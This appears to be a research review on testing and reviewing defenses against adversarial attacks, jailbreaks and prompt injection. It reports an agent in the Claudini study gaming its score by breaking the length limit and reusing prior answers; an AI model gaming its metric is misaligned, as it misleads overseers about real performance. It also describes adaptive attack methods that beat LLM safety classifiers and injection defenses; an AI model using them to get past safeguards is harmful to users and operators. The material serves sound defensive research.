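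Rando and colleagues record the objection that researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones, which were always this difficult. That is probably right, but checking the results still takes as much work. They also consider the objection that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent, because a model should never give certain information, whatever the context. They reply that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so this rule is still hard to define and test. They recommend that papers aimed at scientific understanding study narrow problems with formal definitions. This would make breaks easier to verify, but a successful defense would be weaker evidence about the systems people use.

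### How far researchers have automated breaking

Carlini used a language model to help him break a defense called AI-Guardian in 2023. AutoAdvExBench measures whether AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and act on the results, can break defenses on their own. It contains 75 implementations of image defenses. Of these, 51 are research code from 46 papers, and 24 are Google course exercises that rewrite known defenses to make them easy to study.

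The agent receives the defense's code, a way to run the defended model, 1,000 images, and a limit on how far each image may change, and it must return altered versions of the images. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images falls below half of its ordinary accuracy. The researchers caution that this does not definitively break the published method, because they may have simplified the defense or chosen poor settings for it.

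The scores below come from the final conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), except those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which come from the March 2025 version. Anthropic develops the Claude models.

| Agent | Exercises broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
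| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 perform almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many real defenses. Results on tidy exercises therefore poorly predict how useful an agent would be to a working researcher. Carlini's explanation is that most of the skill is in finding the few important lines among thousands, and whoever wrote the exercises had already done that.

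The March version shows where Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck on the 51 real defenses. The model ran 31 of them in the form an attack needs, computed gradients through 22, made a simple one-step attack work on 13, and broke 11 with a full attack. It therefore failed on 20 defenses before it could test their security, and on only two between the simple attack and the full one. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

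Running the agents was cheap, at $0.51 per defense for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 for OpenAI's o1. Including failed attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $4 for each real defense it broke, assuming it broke 6 of 51. The March version also gives the number of breaks as 9, which would lower the cost to about $3. These figures leave out the hours people spent building the agent and getting the old code to run.

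These scores are from 2024 and 2025 models, and newer agents have since done well on a different task. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents more than 30 published algorithms for attacking language models, a program for scoring new ones and a fixed computing budget. The agents repeatedly wrote a new algorithm, tested it and used the result to plan the next. Most of the experiments used Claude Opus 4.6.

One target was an OpenAI model that checks whether messages are safe. On 40 harmful requests the agent had not used while developing its attacks, the best existing algorithm succeeded 47.5% of the time. Two runs of the agent produced algorithms that reached 75% and 80%. The other target was a Meta model trained to resist prompt injection, and the test was whether planted text could make it output a particular word. The best agent-written algorithms succeeded every time, although the agents had developed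 them on other models and a different task.

The agents' share of the credit for that second result depends on which baseline they are compared with. The first version's abstract, listed on the website of MATS, a research training program, gives 56% for the best existing algorithm. The revised paper gives 82% for the best one after automatic tuning of its settings. If the two tests are otherwise alike, ordinary tuning accounts for more than half of the improvement from 56% to 100%.

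The agents also relied heavily on earlier human work, mostly combining parts of published attacks and adjusting settings. The researchers found no fundamentally new method. When Opus 4.6 started with only one basic attack and internet access, its best error score was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full collection of attacks (lower is better). People also had to watch for cheating. In one run, after the agent ran out of legitimate improvements, it exceeded the permitted length of the attack text and started each attempt from its previous best answer. This improved the score it was optimizing but not its results on the held-out test requests.

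The two projects' results are reasonably consistent. In *Claudini*, agents did very well after the researchers had prepared the target, defined success as a number and supplied the program that computed it. The 2025 agents in AutoAdvExBench found it much harder to reach that point from someone else's code. Neither project tested whether an agent can settle the disputes about harm that Rando and colleagues describe.

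### Whether automation would help defense authors as much

Researchers who build a defense are in some ways better placed than outsiders to use these agents. They have working code, know which lines matter, and have the full model access that the *Claudini* attacks require. They could also give an agent a clean version of their defense, closer to the exercises on which agents did best. *Claudini* argues that surviving such agents should be a minimum requirement for every new defense. If an automated test costs a few dollars and takes some computing time, lack of time is a weak reason to omit it.

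But authors gain less from a test than attackers do, because a defense that survives it has not been proven to work. Next year, the same published defense will face attackers with better agents. Automation also does nothing about the problem Carlini pointed out in 2020, that an author who breaks their own defense usually loses a publishable paper.

Agents are harder to use for building defenses than for building attacks. Anyone can run an attack and see whether it works, but the available score for a defense is how well it survives known attacks, and gradient masking raises that score without making the model more robust. Human researchers have repeatedly produced gradient masking by accident, and an agent that tries hundreds of designs and keeps the highest-scoring one would probably do so too. A second agent could attack each design, but the first would then be searching for designs the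 second fails to break, which may not be robust.

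## Testing your own defense before submission

Researchers who build a defense know it better than later attackers do, and Nasr and colleagues say these researchers are often in the best position to find its weaknesses. Yet published defenses keep failing against attacks that their authors could have run. Authors have little to gain from finding a break before they submit, and thorough testing is hard even for those who want to do it.

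### What an author loses by finding a break

Carlini said in 2020 that someone who has spent six months building a defense has no reason to try seriously to break it, because succeeding would leave them with a negative result, and people don't accept negative results. He doesn't think anyone sets out to run a weak test, but good tests take time, nobody requires them, and an author with a deadline has other uses for that time.

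Some assumed numbers illustrate how large the penalty could be. Suppose that 90% of new defenses are breakable, that a thorough self-test finds 80% of those breaks, and that authors drop any defense they break. Suppose also that reviewers can't tell sound defenses from breakable ones and that each submitted defense has a 25% chance of acceptance. For every 100 defenses that researchers build, the results would be as follows.

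| | No self-test | Thorough self-test |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 100 | 28 |
| Sound defenses among those submitted | 10 (10%) | 10 (36%) |
| Accepted | 25 | 7 |
| Sound defenses among those accepted | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Breakable defenses among those accepted | 22.5 | 4.5 |

Thorough testing cuts an author's chance of publishing a paper from 25% to 7%. It also raises the chance that a surviving defense is sound from 10% to about 36%. The conference publishes the same number of sound defenses either way, so all 18 papers that disappear describe defenses that somebody could have broken later. Readers are much better off, but the authors who did the testing lose publications.

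To remove the penalty, conferences would have to accept thoroughly tested defenses at a higher rate. If b is the share of defenses that are breakable, d the share of breaks that the test finds, and a the usual acceptance rate, the required rate is a / (1 − bd). Here it is 0.25 / 0.28, or about 89%. The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the usual acceptance rate at 25%.

| Breakable defenses | Breaks the test finds | Author's chance of a paper after testing | Survivors that are sound | Acceptance rate needed |
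|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 7% | 36% | 89% |
| 90% | 40% | 16% | 16% | 39% |
| 90% | 90% | 5% | 53% | Over 100% |
| 50% | 80% | 15% | 83% | 42% |

The more breaks a test finds, the more defenses the author has to drop. In the 90% case, once the test finds more than about 83% of the breaks, even guaranteed acceptance wouldn't make up for the dropped defenses.

The 90% is an assumption, but it is consistent with published results. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists three projects that broke 10 of 10, 7 of 9 and 13 of 13 image defenses. Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 language-model defenses they attacked, which brings the total to 42 of 44. Attackers chose most of these targets, so the true share could be lower. Nobody has measured the 80%, and it can't be estimated from published papers, because authors who break their own defense seldom submit it.

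The calculation also leaves out what an author can do after finding a break. They can start again, but if each new design has the same odds, they will need 3.6 designs on average to get one that survives, or about 21 months of work at six months each. They can repair the design, which is quicker, but a repair aimed at one attack may not stop others. Or they can publish the break together with a replacement, as *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) does for an existing jailbreak defense. That works best when the broken defense is already well known, so it helps less with a defense that its author broke before submitting it.

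An author who skips the test also risks having someone else publicly break the defense later. This should matter to anyone who cares about their reputation, but a student may have graduated by then.

### Thirteen defenses that failed despite self-tests

By 2020, most authors were at least trying to break their own defenses, as a 2018 paper and a set of 2019 guidelines had urged. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defense papers with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected thirteen defenses from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS to cover a range of ideas, and broke every one. By Carlini's count, only three of the thirteen papers had not tried an adaptive attack.

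In most cases the original authors had used the right kind of attack and made a mistake in applying it.

| Defense | What was wrong with the original test | Published result | Result under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Relied on gradients that the defense scrambles, and ran for only 20 to 40 steps | 50.0% robust accuracy | 0.16% |
| Error Correcting Codes | Missed a numerical fault that spoiled the gradients | 57% robust accuracy | Under 5% |
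| ME-Net | Did not average over the defense's random choices | About 35% robust accuracy | 15% |
| The Odds are Odd | Pursued the wrong objective | Detected 71.4% of attacks | Detected none |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | Pursued a slightly wrong objective | 30% robust accuracy | 11% |

The first row uses adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples and is one of the few image defenses that have held up under adaptive attack. Adding k-Winners-Take-All weakened this defense because the attack that failed to reveal the flaw during testing was also too weak to generate effective training examples.

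The Odds are Odd shows how an adaptive test can still miss a defense's weakness. The defense adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the classifier's scores change in an unusual way. Its authors had adapted a standard attack to cope with the noise. But the attack was still designed to maximize the classifier's error, so it produced images that made the classifier abnormally confident, and the detector caught those too. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for images whose scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. Once they also accounted for the noise, their attack fooled the classifier every time without being detected.

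Asymmetrical Adversarial Training is the hardest case to blame on incentives. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defense to hold, and wrote that its authors "seemed to have done everything right". The defense has a separate detector for each class, and an attacker has to fool only the detector for the class the classifier wrongly chose. The authors' attack also tried to raise the scores of other detectors, using up some of the permitted change to the image. This small inefficiency made the defense look almost three times as robust as it was.

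The thirteen results also suggest that typical self-tests find far fewer than 80% of breaks. If they found 80%, and 90% of new defenses were breakable, then about 64% of the defenses that passed would still be breakable, and the chance that all ten self-tested defenses were breakable would be about 1%. If self-tests found only 20% of breaks, that chance would be 27%. This is a rough guide because the thirteen weren't a random sample, but it suggests weak tests more than bad luck.

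Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the team behind each of the thirteen papers and offered them the code or the adversarial images. Twelve teams replied and confirmed the breaks, and the thirteenth did not respond.

### Twelve language-model defenses

Nasr and colleagues repeated the exercise for language models in October 2025 and later presented the work at USENIX Security. They attacked twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some use a second model as a filter, and some rely on a check whose details the attacker isn't supposed to know. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses.

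They used gradients against one defense, but mostly relied on two other automated methods. In one, they trained a language model to write better attacks by rewarding it for progress. In the other, a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising earlier attempts. They also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants collectively beat every challenge.

The table shows results for six of the defenses on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tests come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a language model carries out office and travel tasks while reading text that an attacker has tampered with. The static attack is a fixed template that comes with the benchmark.

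| Defense | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard stop every attack in the static test but fail most of the time against the adaptive one. PIGuard gives some protection, but the model completes only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. The static test is even less informative on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, because its attacks never succeed even when the model has no defense. Any defense added to that model would get a perfect score, even though the adaptive search beats the undefended model 75% of the time.

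Nasr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing of language-model defenses is "strictly *worse*" than in adversarial machine learning a decade ago, given the return to static test sets and generic algorithms. The comparison seems too strong, since Tramèr and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Nasr's 2025 paper, found almost no adaptive testing in 2017. The claim that testing has got worse since 2020 is easier to defend.

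The twelve defenses don't represent every kind either. Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the system plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack would be sure to fail in most of the chosen tests. They add that such designs suit fewer tasks. Five of the fourteen researchers helped write the CaMeL paper, so it would be useful for others to test it. *AutoDojo* (2026) offers some outside evidence on a related approach. It examined five defenses that had kept the success rate of static attacks near zero, and adaptive attacks regained some success against all except Progent, which restricts the actions an agent can take.

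None of the researchers behind the twelve defenses seem to have published a reply. Nasr and colleagues say they notified the companies whose models they used in the competition, but they don't mention writing to these researchers. The lack of replies doesn't mean the researchers agree, and there is less outside confirmation here than for the thirteen image defenses. Chawin Sitawarin did help break his own work, since he co-wrote both the 2025 paper and StruQ, one of the twelve. There is also independent evidence about Circuit Breakers, another of the twelve. *Revisiting JBShield* recounts that Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler broke both released models every time by making three changes to an attack from the defense's original evaluation.

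### Stating the claim before testing it

An honest self-test starts with a claim that a result could refute and a threat model that specifies which attacks count. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) has a usefully concrete threat model. The attacker knows how the defense works, including its prompts and decision rules, but has no access to its weights. They can change a pop-up and the appearance of pages they control, but can't alter the user's task, the agent or the defense.

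Before running the test, authors should also write down what each possible result would mean. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for defenses that check an agent's actions. If attacks still almost never succeed after strong, adaptive optimization, these defenses are better than the previous generation. If the defenses fail as earlier ones did, the reported numbers weren't measuring security. Authors can also set a threshold, such as a 5% attack success rate, above which they will call the defense broken. An author who waits until after the test can always find a reason to call a successful attack unrealistic.

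Overclaiming is the usual mistake at this stage, and Carlini thinks reviewers encourage it. As far as he could tell in 2020, authors had to claim that a defense worked in all threat models to get it accepted, and conferences turned down good papers with narrower claims. The paper on one of the thirteen defenses claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits after an attacker changed 55 pixels. Changing 25 can be enough to make a person read a different digit, so the claim was implausible before anyone ran an attack.

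Narrow claims about a defense can hold up well. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine setups with more than 20,000 attacks designed to extract secrets from a model. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used ordinary program code to check each response before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This check protects only particular secrets and wouldn't stop an agent from deleting a file, but an author can state that limit and test the defense within it.

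### Attacking by hand and adapting the attack

The next step is for the authors to attack the defense themselves before they automate anything. With a language model, this means typing attempts, reading the answers and changing the next attempt accordingly. With an image classifier, it mostly means looking through the results for numbers that make no sense. Tramèr and colleagues found several of these in published papers:

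- One defense kept nearly 40% accuracy when every pixel could move by half its full range. An attacker with that much freedom can turn any picture plain gray, so the attack must have been failing.
- Another misclassified unaltered images 5–10% of the time, because of its own random choices. An attacker could just submit the same image until it got one wrong.
- A third paper reported success rates of 8.5% and over 32% for two versions of an attack that normally differ by a few points. The authors had written their own version of projected gradient descent and left out a standard step.

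All of these checks are quick. Authors miss them because they tend to test the weaknesses they had in mind when designing the defense, and Carlini says people trained in machine learning don't easily adopt a security mindset. Experience building defenses seems to help. In Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail Inject* (2025), the second-place team said its earlier work on detecting prompt injections gave it a significant advantage at the start.

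After attacking by hand, the authors should build an attack around the defense's design. Reusing an attack that broke an earlier defense isn't enough because, as Tramèr and colleagues explain, for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it and is still not robust. They recommend finding the one or two parts on which the defense depends and attacking those as simply as possible. Each extra component in an attack is another place for a mistake, and a simple attack is easier to diagnose when it fails.

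Knowing how a defense works can make an attack much more successful. Against MELON on one model, the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defense and 95% of the time with it.

Many authors now test their defense against an attack tailored to it, but often only one. *MINE* (2026) presents a defense that removes suspicious passages from documents before a model uses them. The researchers designed an attack that used full knowledge of the method and gave the attacker two chances to get past the filter. It succeeded 4.76% of the time on one dataset and 23.20% on another. This is a better test than a list of old attacks, but the same researchers designed both the filter and the only attack tailored to it, so the attack probably doesn't exploit any weakness they overlooked in the filter.

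Software can now supply some of the missing ideas for attacks. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no automated tool could test a defense comprehensively, and the best tool at the time only partly succeeded against two defenses that their own attacks broke completely. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a NeurIPS workshop paper, describes coding assistants that read a defense's code, worked out its hidden assumptions and wrote attacks that targeted them. The assistants raised attack success rates by up to 50–60% on three recent defenses, and an author can run the same kind of test in an afternoon.

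### Deciding when the attack has had enough time

Authors should keep increasing the attacker's budget until the results level off. For an image classifier, the budget is mainly the number of steps and random starting points. For a language model, it is the number of attempts and the strength of the model that writes them.

Stopping the attack too soon is the most common mistake and the easiest to correct. One of the thirteen image defenses had been tested against attacks of only ten steps. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested language-model agents against an attacker who could change approach after each response. When they counted only the first attempt, the attack success rate was 0–1%, which would make almost any defense look good. Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 attempts per test case. Among the cases where the attack eventually succeeded, the median number of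 attempts ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defense. An author who stopped after 12 attempts would have missed at least half of these successes for every combination of model and defense.

A flat curve can also mislead, because a weak attack levels off early. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) compared two automated attacks on the same 80 test cases. The first broke 2 of them, and giving it more turns didn't seem to help. The second broke 6 with just 25 attempts per case. Someone who had run only the first attack would have seen the results level off at 2 and wrongly concluded that the defense was secure in the other 78 cases.

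Attacks can also improve suddenly. When Nasr and colleagues trained a model to attack a defense called Data Sentinel, it made almost no progress at first. Midway through training it had a few partial successes, then improved quickly until it could beat the defense reliably. So authors should try at least two very different attacks, and continue well past the point where progress first seems to stall.

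Researchers should also check that the attack can succeed against the undefended model. If it can't, its failure against the defended one is not evidence that the defense works. For images, the equivalent check is to remove the limit on how far the pixels can change. An attack that still can't bring accuracy to zero is faulty.

Cost is an obstacle to thorough testing. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) limits its adaptive attacks to 40 test cases per model because running every attack on every case would be "prohibitively expensive". The researchers picked cases where the model was already vulnerable, which makes good use of a small sample. But if an attack fails on all 40 cases in a random sample, its true success rate could still be as high as 7% at the usual 95% confidence level, which could mean many successful attacks on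 an agent that reads hundreds of emails a day.

A larger budget creates another problem, because an automated attack will exploit faults in the scoring. Nasr and colleagues found that one attacker had raised its score by repeating a string many times. This made the target model more likely to echo the string but did not test the defense. They checked all their successful attacks by hand. Authors should also read a sample of the failed attacks, since an automated judge can miss a success and authors have less reason to look for missed successes than for false ones.

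### Asking outsiders and releasing the code

People who didn't build the defense won't share its authors' assumptions. Nasr and colleagues compared their automated search with the participants in a competition on 29 combinations of task, model and defense. Together, the participants succeeded on all 29, while the search succeeded on 69%. Only three people attempted every combination. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. If one colleague tries to break a defense and fails, that is therefore weak evidence that it works, and most research groups can't recruit 500 people for a competition.

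Outsiders also need enough information. Participants in the competition didn't know which defense they faced, or whether there was one. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers the details of any defenses. A grand prize winner in Microsoft's challenge complained that contestants couldn't read the AI's response, although a real attacker could have done so by practicing on their own account. If testers know less than the attacker in the threat model, their failure to break a defense is weaker evidence that it works. Authors who can't afford a competition can still swap defenses with another group and give that group the code, the trained model and a few weeks to attack it.

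The last step is to release everything an attacker in the threat model would have. Nasr and colleagues ask for public code and an easy way for people to interact with the defense. Releasing trained models also matters. Adversarially training one version of ME-Net would have taken about ten years of processor time, and Tramèr and colleagues couldn't get a trained copy from its authors, so they tested only the other versions, which failed.

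Authors also have a reason to withhold their code. All thirteen teams in the 2020 project had published their code or shared it on request, which let Tramèr and colleagues break their defenses so convincingly. A team that releases nothing is much harder to refute, and it loses very little by keeping its code private unless reviewers ask for it.

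## Reviewing a defense paper

Reviewers have a few weeks to decide whether a defense works, and they seldom run an attack themselves. At ICLR, they have accepted defenses whose weak points were visible in the papers' results. According to Eykholt and colleagues, reviewers have also rejected defenses on unspecified suspicions. Reviewers could reduce both problems by naming the attack or missing test that worries them.

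### How reviewers came to expect adaptive attacks

The demand for adaptive attacks owes a lot to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which showed how much ICLR 2018 reviewers had missed. In their conference slides, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner counted 13 defense papers at ICLR that year, but their paper covers only 12. Two of these came with proofs, one claimed only black-box security, and the other nine claimed white-box robustness without a proof. The three researchers examined all nine under each paper's own threat model, breaking six completely and one partially. One of those seven was a detection method that its authors said they had not meant as a defense.

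Unlike most attackers, they tested the defense in every accepted paper of one kind instead of choosing their targets, so the result is a fair measure of what reviewers let through that year.

A careful reader could have spotted several of the problems without running any code.

| Defense | Gap visible in the original paper | Accuracy its authors reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
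| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | A black-box attack did more damage than the white-box attack | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | The authors dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible" | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | The authors did not attack the complete system, because its gradients were hard to compute | 46% | 9% |
| Input transformations | White-box attacks failed, and the authors credited randomness that the attacker couldn't see | Over 60% | 0% |

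In the first row, the reasoning is that an attacker with white-box access can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the white-box attack should do at least as well. The thermometer encoding team found that images made on a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack left accuracy at 80%. The white-box attack was therefore missing adversarial images that existed. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of the same fault: a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, random guessing finds adversarial inputs that the gradient attack missed, or a larger permitted change does not help the attacker. Reviewers can look for all of these in a results table.

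In February 2019, Carlini and colleagues published their guidelines for authors and reviewers. They call the test against adaptive attackers the most important part of any defense paper. They also give a long checklist, but warn reviewers not to use it as a pass-or-fail test. The first item under "common severe flaws" is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. They say that some useless defenses probably satisfy every item, while some of the strongest, including the best-known form of adversarial training, do not.

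The community's evaluation guidelines were influential. Tramèr and colleagues found that nearly every defense paper included adaptive attacks by 2020, and one ICLR 2020 reviewer was already referring authors to the guidelines.

But one sentence in them causes trouble when reviewers use it to decide whether to accept a paper: "All attacks that might work must be shown to be ineffective." This is good advice for authors, who should keep looking for attacks for as long as they can. But no paper of eight or nine pages can rule out every attack, so a reviewer who makes this a condition for acceptance can always ask for more.

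### Why unsound defenses still get in

At ICLR 2020, three reviewers each gave k-Winners-Take-All an 8. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Crawl and Visualize ICLR 2020 OpenReview Data*, a copy of the conference's public scores, no submission had a higher average, and only 33 of the other 2,593 matched it. Accepted papers averaged 6.24. The conference also chose it as one of 108 spotlight papers. About two months after the decisions, Tramèr and colleagues reduced the defense's accuracy under attack to almost zero.

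Gradient masking was already known when these reviewers were working. The ICLR 2018 breaks were almost two years old by then, and the guidelines had been out for most of a year.

Carlini partly blames a shortage of qualified reviewers for the acceptance of flawed defense papers. He estimated in 2020 that the latest ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had each received between 50 and 100 defense papers. With that many submissions, he argued, a few flawed ones would get in by luck because none of their reviewers could see the flaw.

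Suppose that 30% of reviewers can tell a good evaluation from a weak one, and that each paper gets three reviewers at random. The chance that none of the three can do this is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. At that rate, about 26 of 75 defense papers would have no reviewer able to judge the evaluation.

| Share of reviewers who can judge an evaluation | Papers out of 75 with no such reviewer (three reviewers each) | Papers out of 75 with no such reviewer (four reviewers each) |
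|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 | 49 |
| 30% | 26 | 18 |
| 50% | 9 | 5 |
| 70% | 2 | Under 1 |

If 30% of reviewers can judge the evaluation, about 59 of the 75 papers would have at most one such reviewer among their three. A lone qualified reviewer might have to persuade two others who liked the paper.

If 90% of the defenses are breakable, and reviewers who can't judge the evaluation accept a quarter of the papers they review, then about six breakable defenses would get in from the 26 papers alone. This assumes that a qualified reviewer always catches the flaw and gets the paper rejected. If reviewers missed the flaws in the other 49 papers a fifth of the time, the total would be about eight. These figures are consistent with Carlini's "at least a few", but the agreement is weak evidence because every input is a guess.

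Conferences let reviewers bid for papers instead of assigning them at random, so specialists probably review more defenses than the calculation implies. The area chair may also know the field. But Carlini argues that judging an evaluation takes different experience from the rest of machine learning, so some reviewers may not realize they lack it.

The number of submissions has risen steeply since then. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on how machine learning conferences handle errors, put that year's NeurIPS submissions at over 27,000, citing a news site. NeurIPS itself counted 21,575 valid submissions to its main track. Neither figure counts defenses separately. If defenses made up 2.9% of main-track submissions, the share that 75 papers would have made up at ICLR 2020, NeurIPS would have received about 620. If 30% of reviewers were qualified to judge the evaluation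 and each paper had three reviewers, about 210 of those defenses would have had no qualified reviewer.

This estimate applies a share from one conference in 2020 to another in 2025, so it could easily be off by a factor of two. It may also overstate how many reviewers are qualified, since Schaeffer and colleagues say that submissions have grown much faster than the number of people who can review them well. If the qualified share had dropped to 10%, about 450 defenses would have had no qualified reviewer.

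They also point out reviewers have little reason to put in extra work. The best reviewers get free registration, and a conference can reject the papers of authors who review carelessly, though it rarely does. They consider serious reform of reviewing impractical because of these weak incentives and the short schedule, and would rather correct errors after publication.

A smaller change, assigning one qualified reviewer to every defense paper, might still help a lot. The problem in the calculation comes from assigning reviewers at random. If each qualified reviewer took five papers, 75 defenses would need only 15 of them, and 620 would need about 125. A conference the size of NeurIPS can probably find that many, although Schaeffer and colleagues report that area chairs already struggle to match papers with suitable reviewers. These reviewers would still miss some flaws. Even Tramèr and colleagues,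 who include some of the most experienced attackers in the field, at first expected one of the thirteen defenses they attacked to hold.

### Two defenses that ICLR 2020 rejected

Skeptical reviewers can also reject a defense that works. Eykholt and colleagues say that mere suspicion of weak testing often leads to rejection, and they cite two papers rejected by the conference that honored k-Winners-Take-All.

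The first paper, by Jasjeet Dhaliwal and Kyle Hambrook, presents a defense based on compressive sensing, a set of methods for reconstructing a signal from incomplete or corrupted data. The defense treats the attacker's changes as corruption and tries to recover the original image before passing it to the classifier. Dhaliwal and Hambrook prove limits on how far the recovered image can be from the original. One reviewer nevertheless called the method "merely a clever version of gradient masking", arguing that its many discrete operations make an attack harder to design without making the network more robust.

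There were some grounds for that suspicion. The method extends an earlier defense from NeurIPS 2018. In the public NeurIPS reviews of what appears to be that earlier paper, a reviewer praised "a clever use of compressive sensing" and noted that the defense had withstood known attacks. Soon after ICLR rejected the extension, Tramèr and colleagues broke the earlier defense, one of thirteen they broke. Their attack doesn't show whether the extension works, because Dhaliwal and Hambrook used other recovery algorithms and covered more kinds of attack. The proofs don't show this either, because limiting the error in the recovered image doesn't guarantee that the classifier will label it correctly.

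The other rejected paper, by Zhehui Chen and colleagues, proposes a form of adversarial training. A second neural network learns to produce the training examples while the classifier learns to resist them. This network replaces a fixed procedure such as projected gradient descent. A reviewer suggested following the community's guidelines and running an adaptive evaluation. According to Eykholt and colleagues, Chen and colleagues had already done so. Chen's group asked how to design a stronger adaptive attack, and nobody answered.

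Eykholt and colleagues have no connection to either team and take no position on whether the defenses work, but their account gives mostly the defense authors' side. They quote only a few sentences from the reviews, to support an argument about unfair treatment, and the papers may have had other problems. The unanswered question is still hard to excuse, because if the reviewer had an attack in mind, they could have named it in a sentence.

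Other conferences published both defenses. *Compressive Recovery Defense* appeared in July 2020 at IJCNN, a neural network conference. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* appeared in 2021 at AISTATS, a conference on statistics and machine learning. In its experiments, the defense outperformed existing adversarial training methods on two image datasets. So the rejections delayed publication and perhaps meant less prestige for the authors, but they didn't keep the work out of print. Later acceptance doesn't show that ICLR was wrong, since the later reviewers may have known less about attacks.

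ICLR 2020 was also open to defenses in general. Besides k-Winners-Take-All, it accepted a paper that combined adversarial training with provable defenses and gave it a full talk, which only 48 papers received.

The contrast with k-Winners-Take-All is more troubling than either rejection alone. In the same year, one set of reviewers rejected a defense at least partly because they suspected gradient masking, while another gave top marks to k-Winners-Take-All, which relied on it. Neither group seems to have seen a test that could distinguish gradient masking from real robustness.

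### What a reviewer can fairly ask for

After so many breaks, reviewers have good reason to doubt any new defense. But doubting every defense equally doesn't help them choose between two of them. Suppose that 10 of 100 submitted defenses are sound. If reviewers reject half on general suspicion, about 5 of the remaining 50 will be sound, which is still 10%. If they instead ask specific questions that lead them to reject 60% of the breakable defenses and none of the sound ones, 46 will remain, and 10 of those (22%) will be sound.

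A reviewer who doubts a defense should name either an attack that might work or a particular gap in the tests. The reviewer of the compressive-sensing paper came close to doing this. Discrete operations are a definite reason to expect gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues had already published an attack that gets around them. The attacker runs the defense as usual but computes the gradient as if the discrete step had returned the image unchanged. This approximation is good when the step's output is close to its input, as it should be in a defense that tries to recover the original image. The reviewer could have named this attack and asked for the defense's accuracy against it.

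A reviewer of the adversarial training paper could have used the guidelines to make a much more useful request than "follow the guidelines". The guidelines warn against testing only with the attack used in training, because the classifier may have learned to resist only that attack. Here a neural network generated the training attacks, so the reviewer could have asked for results against a long run of projected gradient descent and against an attack that uses no gradients. If the authors had already run both tests, the reviewer would have had to find a better objection or drop this one.

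This rule is hard for reviewers to follow. Someone who has seen many broken defenses may sense that a new one will fail without knowing how, and finding out can take days. Running the attack can take even longer if the authors haven't released their code. Athalye and colleagues had complete code for only four of the nine ICLR 2018 defenses when they wrote their paper, and they spent five times as long rebuilding defenses as testing them. So a reviewer should be free to point out a gap in the evaluation instead of supplying an attack. Noting that an attack ran for only 20 steps, for example, takes a minute. Authors have only a few days to reply, so it also makes sense to ask for the one test most likely to change the reviewer's mind instead of ten.

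Reviewers should also judge a defense within its stated threat model, as attackers must. Authors may limit what the attacker can change and what access the attacker has, if they can justify the limits, but they may not choose which attack the attacker uses. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for assuming the attacker doesn't know the defense exists. Athalye and colleagues object to artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, arguing that a model is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

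Dhaliwal and Hambrook claimed protection under three measures of how much an image has changed, so reviewers could fairly expect strong tests under each. Reviewers could also have found the evidence good enough for one measure and asked the authors to drop the other two claims. In the adversarial training case, this rule would probably have changed nothing, since Eykholt and colleagues' account doesn't suggest that the reviewer asked about attacks outside the threat model.

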